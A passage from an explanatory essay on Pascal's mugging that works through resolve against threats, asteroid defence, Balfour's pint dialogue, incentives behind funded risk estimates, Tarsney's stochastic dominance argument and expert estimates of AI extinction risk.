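A human victim has a further problem, because his resolve may have no effect on the stranger. Let a be the chance that the stranger recognises a person who will refuse and leaves him alone. Suppose that he otherwise makes the threat, that he spares anyone who pays, and that D now stands for the harm multiplied by the chance that he can inflict it. Being resolute is better than being ready to pay only if

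(1 − a) × D < w

If the stranger recognises resolve 60% of the time, resolve is worth having only when the harm D is less than 2.5 times the payment. If he is 99% accurate, as the driver in the desert is at detecting lies, the limit is 100 times the payment. For a harm a million times the payment, he would have to recognise resolve more than 99.9999% of the time.

The mugger may rely on how people in general respond to threats, in which case Pascal's private decision to refuse makes no difference to him. A mugger could more easily predict the AI in Yudkowsky's original post. As Yudkowsky puts it, "An AI is its code", and a mugger with a copy of the code could test how it responds.

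Pascal may also be unable to keep his resolution. Parfit notes that people who believe an act would be irrational may need drugs or hypnosis to become disposed to do it. They would do even better to appear to ignore threats while remaining ready to give in. In a single meeting with no witnesses, Pascal has good reason to pretend in this way, and a mugger who knows this has little reason to believe him.

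## Tiny chances of vast outcomes when there is no adversary

Strategic reasons to refuse apply only when someone can respond to our policy, so they do not apply to asteroid defence. An asteroid's path does not depend on whether people have a reputation for paying to deflect asteroids. There is also no suspicious request, as there is when a man who claims unlimited powers asks for 10 livres. Any reason to refuse must therefore be epistemic or evaluative.

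### Asteroid defence

In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Lewis (2022) puts the rate of "planet killer" collisions at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. If such a collision would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 800 to 8,000 deaths per century. Lewis thinks most people are glad that someone is working on the risk.

These figures come from the record of past impacts, so we don't have to take a stranger's word for them. Astronomers have found no large asteroid on a collision course, which lowers the estimated risk further. After a thorough enough search, another telescope might not be worth its price. A telescope is much more likely to help prevent a collision than to cause one, so equally unlikely benefits of doing nothing don't cancel out the case for searching.

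Some of the evaluative reasons for refusing the mugger would also rule out asteroid defence. Someone who ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would spend nothing on it, although Monton's much lower threshold would allow it. An agent whose utility is capped at a million happy days would give up at most about one happy day to remove a one in a million risk to everyone alive. Kaczmarek's rule about outlandish outcomes does not rule out asteroid defence, because a collision, like the snow in Moonshot, fits everything we believe about the world.

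### A pint to save humanity

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) imagines a mugger who relies on research instead of magic. In a pub, the mugger meets a descendant of Pascal who counts everyone's happiness equally and places no upper limit on utility. The mugger hands him papers on the future of humanity. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could still be born.

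The mugger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. Pascal gives this a credence of one in a billion. The mugger adds that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill and can keep the factory running only if it sells another pint. Pascal gives this part a credence of one in a million, conditional on the plague story being true. His credence in the whole story is therefore 10⁻¹⁵, and buying the mugger a pint saves ten lives in expectation.

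Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway, and puts the chance at 99%. That reduces the benefit to a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days per life, this is still 2,000 days (the dialogue gives 200), and he buys the pint.

This mugger avoids several of the earlier replies:

- Pascal hears how much is at stake before he states any credence, so he has not committed himself to one figure for every possible promise, as Bostrom's Pascal did.
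- Plagues, vaccines and unpaid bills are not outlandish, so Kaczmarek's rule does not clearly let Pascal ignore them.
- The leverage penalty does not help much. Ordinary evidence shows Pascal that he lives early in human history, so the penalty mostly concerns his being the one decisive person among the eight billion now alive. His credence of 10⁻¹⁵ is already far below one in eight billion.

Pascal can still doubt the mugger's motives. The man has left his wallet at home and wants a beer, so he has an obvious reason to invent the story, and a vaccine company could surely borrow £2. These doubts are more useful here than they were against Bostrom's mugger, because the research limits how much this mugger can say is at stake. If Pascal values the price of a pint at one happy day, he should refuse once his credence falls below 1 in 2 × 10²⁰. The mugger could cite a higher estimate, such as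 the 10⁵² future lives that Tarsney (2019) quotes from Bostrom in *Exceeding Expectations*, but he cannot keep raising the figure and still appeal to research.

### Mugged by the future

The argument in the second half of the dialogue does not depend on the mugger's offer. Pascal has accepted that a tiny chance of preventing extinction is worth a pint, and the mugger points out that everything he does might affect that chance. If Pascal drives to one shop, he might collide with a diplomat who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange branding might put a political leader in a bad temper, so shopping there could also bring disaster closer.

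Pascal suggests treating the risks as equal and choosing the shop he prefers. The mugger replies that two stories need not be equally plausible just because you can tell both. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, a difference in risk of 10⁻¹⁸ between the shops is worth 200 happy days, far more than any difference in the groceries.

This resembles the dispute about whether rewards for refusing cancel out the mugger's reward, but Pascal's position is stronger here because nobody has told him that either shop is safer, and he made up the story about the orange packaging himself. If he has no more reason to fear one shop than the other, he can reasonably assign them the same risk. However, he admits that the risks are probably not exactly the same, and an expected utility maximiser cannot ignore a difference just because it is small. Balfour gives him no way to avoid this problem except to stop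 maximising.

### Estimates from people who need funding

In these cases the figures come from researchers instead of a mugger, but researchers may have incentives of their own. A charity that works to prevent extinction will raise more money if donors think extinction is likely and the charity is effective. If donors always give to whoever reports the largest expected benefit, charities have a reason to report larger benefits, much as Pascal's payments give frauds a reason to approach him.

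This restores only part of the adversarial case. Donors may cause the estimates to rise without causing more asteroids to approach. Outsiders can also check much of the work. Anyone can repeat the calculation of ten quadrillion future people, and astronomers who receive nothing from the charity can search the same sky. But it is much harder to check how much a donation reduces the risk, because nobody can observe a fall of one in a billion.

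Estimates can also be too high when everyone is honest, because people who fear a danger are more likely to study it. In 2023, Karger and colleagues brought together 80 experts on threats to humanity and 89 forecasters with good records on shorter-term questions. Even after they exchanged arguments, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median forecaster put it at 1%. The experts may know more, or the field may attract worried people, and we can't tell which from these figures.

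A sixfold difference matters to a funder choosing between two projects of similar value, but hardly matters to someone who multiplies the chance by 10¹⁶ lives. Donors can respond to exaggeration by rewarding estimates that others have checked. If they refused everyone who mentions a small chance of disaster, they would also turn away the people who track asteroids.

### Stochastic dominance

Someone who accepts an estimate may still prefer a smaller, certain benefit. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the rest of the world often makes this preference irrational.

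His argument uses stochastic dominance, one of the principles that Russell combined. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. *Exceeding Expectations* illustrates this with two tickets for one toss of a fair coin. The first pays $1 on heads and the second pays $2 on tails. Both give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2. The second therefore dominates, even though the first pays more if the coin lands heads. Almost every theory of rational choice forbids choosing a dominated option.

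Dominance alone rarely settles a choice. Suppose you can either do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or lose one. The gamble has an expected gain of half a life, but it does not dominate, because doing nothing avoids any risk of a loss.

Now suppose you care about the total value in the world, measured in lives, and know little about the part you cannot affect. In this invented example, the likeliest total for that part is 0, and each step away from 0 is 0.9 times as likely as the one before. The table shows the chance that the overall total reaches various levels:

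| Overall total of at least | If you do nothing | If you take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| −10 | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 6.8% |

The gamble also does better at every level not shown. Winning raises the total to a given level if the rest of the world is one or two lives short of it. Losing takes the total below that level only if the rest of the world reaches it exactly. You are as likely to win as to lose, and being one or two lives short is at least 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 times as likely as reaching the level exactly.

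A rational person should therefore take the gamble however cautious they are, even if their utility is bounded, provided that a greater total always has greater utility for them.

Tarsney proves that this happens quite generally. An option with a higher expected value than another will dominate it once the uncertainty about everything else is spread widely enough, as long as the probability of extreme totals does not fall too quickly. He thinks our uncertainty meets these conditions. The universe extends far beyond what we can observe, nobody knows an upper limit on its size, and we do not know how many beings it contains or whether their lives are good on average. He considers a spread of a billion lives a safe minimum. He admits that an infinite universe would complicate the argument, because it is unclear how to compare infinite totals.

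### Why distant lives should matter

It may seem absurd that strangers in other galaxies could affect whether you should take a gamble here. Wilkinson made a similar complaint about letting facts about the Indus Valley affect such a choice.

Tarsney answers with a story about a man, also called Methuselah, who is the only conscious being there will ever be. He can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a box will add a random number of happy or unhappy years to his life, typically thousands. Choosing the 100 years no longer guarantees him at least 100, because the box might take them away. If the box's numbers are spread widely enough, the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching 100 years, or any other total. Tarsney argues that distant lives play the same part as the box for someone who values everyone's happiness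 equally.

The argument requires the uncertainty to be independent of the gamble, but some of our uncertainty is not. For example, if we are unsure which animals are conscious, the answer may change both the value of the rest of the world and the value of a project to help animals.

### Where the result stops

Uncertainty about the rest of the world does not make every long shot dominant. In the example above, saving one life for certain brings the overall total to at least 1 if the rest of the world is at 0 or higher, which has a probability of 52.6%. A 5% chance of saving a trillion lives brings the total to at least 1 with a probability of only 50%: 5% from winning, plus 45% from losing when the rest of the world is already at 1 or higher. Replacing the trillion with a googol would not raise the 50%, because a bigger prize does not make winning more likely.

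Tarsney's own figures show the gap growing as the chances shrink. He supposes that you are 95% sure the rest of the world is within 500 lives of zero, and considers gambles with a 50% chance of costing one life:

| Possible benefit | Chance needed for positive expected value | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Two lives saved | 25% | about 25.2% |
| 2,000 lives saved | 0.025% | about 0.3% |

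A small chance of a vast prize can dominate a certain benefit only if the chance is at least roughly the benefit divided by the spread of the uncertainty. The spread here is the width of the range that contains the middle half of the probability. If the spread is a billion lives, the chance must be at least about one in a billion to dominate saving one life for certain.

The same rule gives Balfour's Pascal a reason to refuse. If buying the pint means giving up one happy day, or 1/20,000 of a life, the threshold is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. His credence of 10⁻¹⁵ is lower, so dominance does not require him to buy the pint, however many future lives the mugger mentions.

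But this protection depends on the spread. If the spread were a trillion lives, the threshold would fall to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and he would have to buy the pint. An equally impartial victim of Bostrom's mugger, with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, would have to hand over a wallet worth one happy day. Someone who cares only about his own life has much less uncertainty of this kind, so he has more freedom to refuse.

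In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) concludes that people must very often follow expected value in practice but may depart from it in sufficiently extreme cases.

### AI catastrophe and the label

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on Pascal's mugging, the term requires a very small probability as well as very high stakes. Some people use it to dismiss concern about an AI catastrophe, but many who worry about AI think the probability is several per cent or more. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is "not an extreme position". Anyone who thinks such figures are far too high is disputing the evidence rather than how to treat tiny chances.

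Even when a catastrophe is likely, any one person may have only a small chance of preventing it. Gowers discusses Jacob Tsimerman, who announced just after receiving a Fields Medal that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure includes only people now alive, and it is correct only if the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. Reducing a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value would save about 800,000 lives in expectation.

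If a thousand mathematicians shared the credit equally, each would reduce the risk by one in a million and save about 8,000 lives in expectation. The forum's page compares work on AI safety to voting because a voter in a large election has a similarly small chance of changing the result. The individual's chance is small because many people contribute, not because the group is unlikely to achieve anything.

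The 0.1% is a supposition, though, and Gowers says he does not know how worried to be. The work might achieve much less, or make matters worse. A critic who doubts that mathematicians can help has an epistemic reason to refuse, even if the catastrophe is likely. The comparison with Pascal's mugging is apt if the group's chance of success is tiny, say one in a quadrillion, and only the lives of ten quadrillion future people make the effort seem worthwhile.
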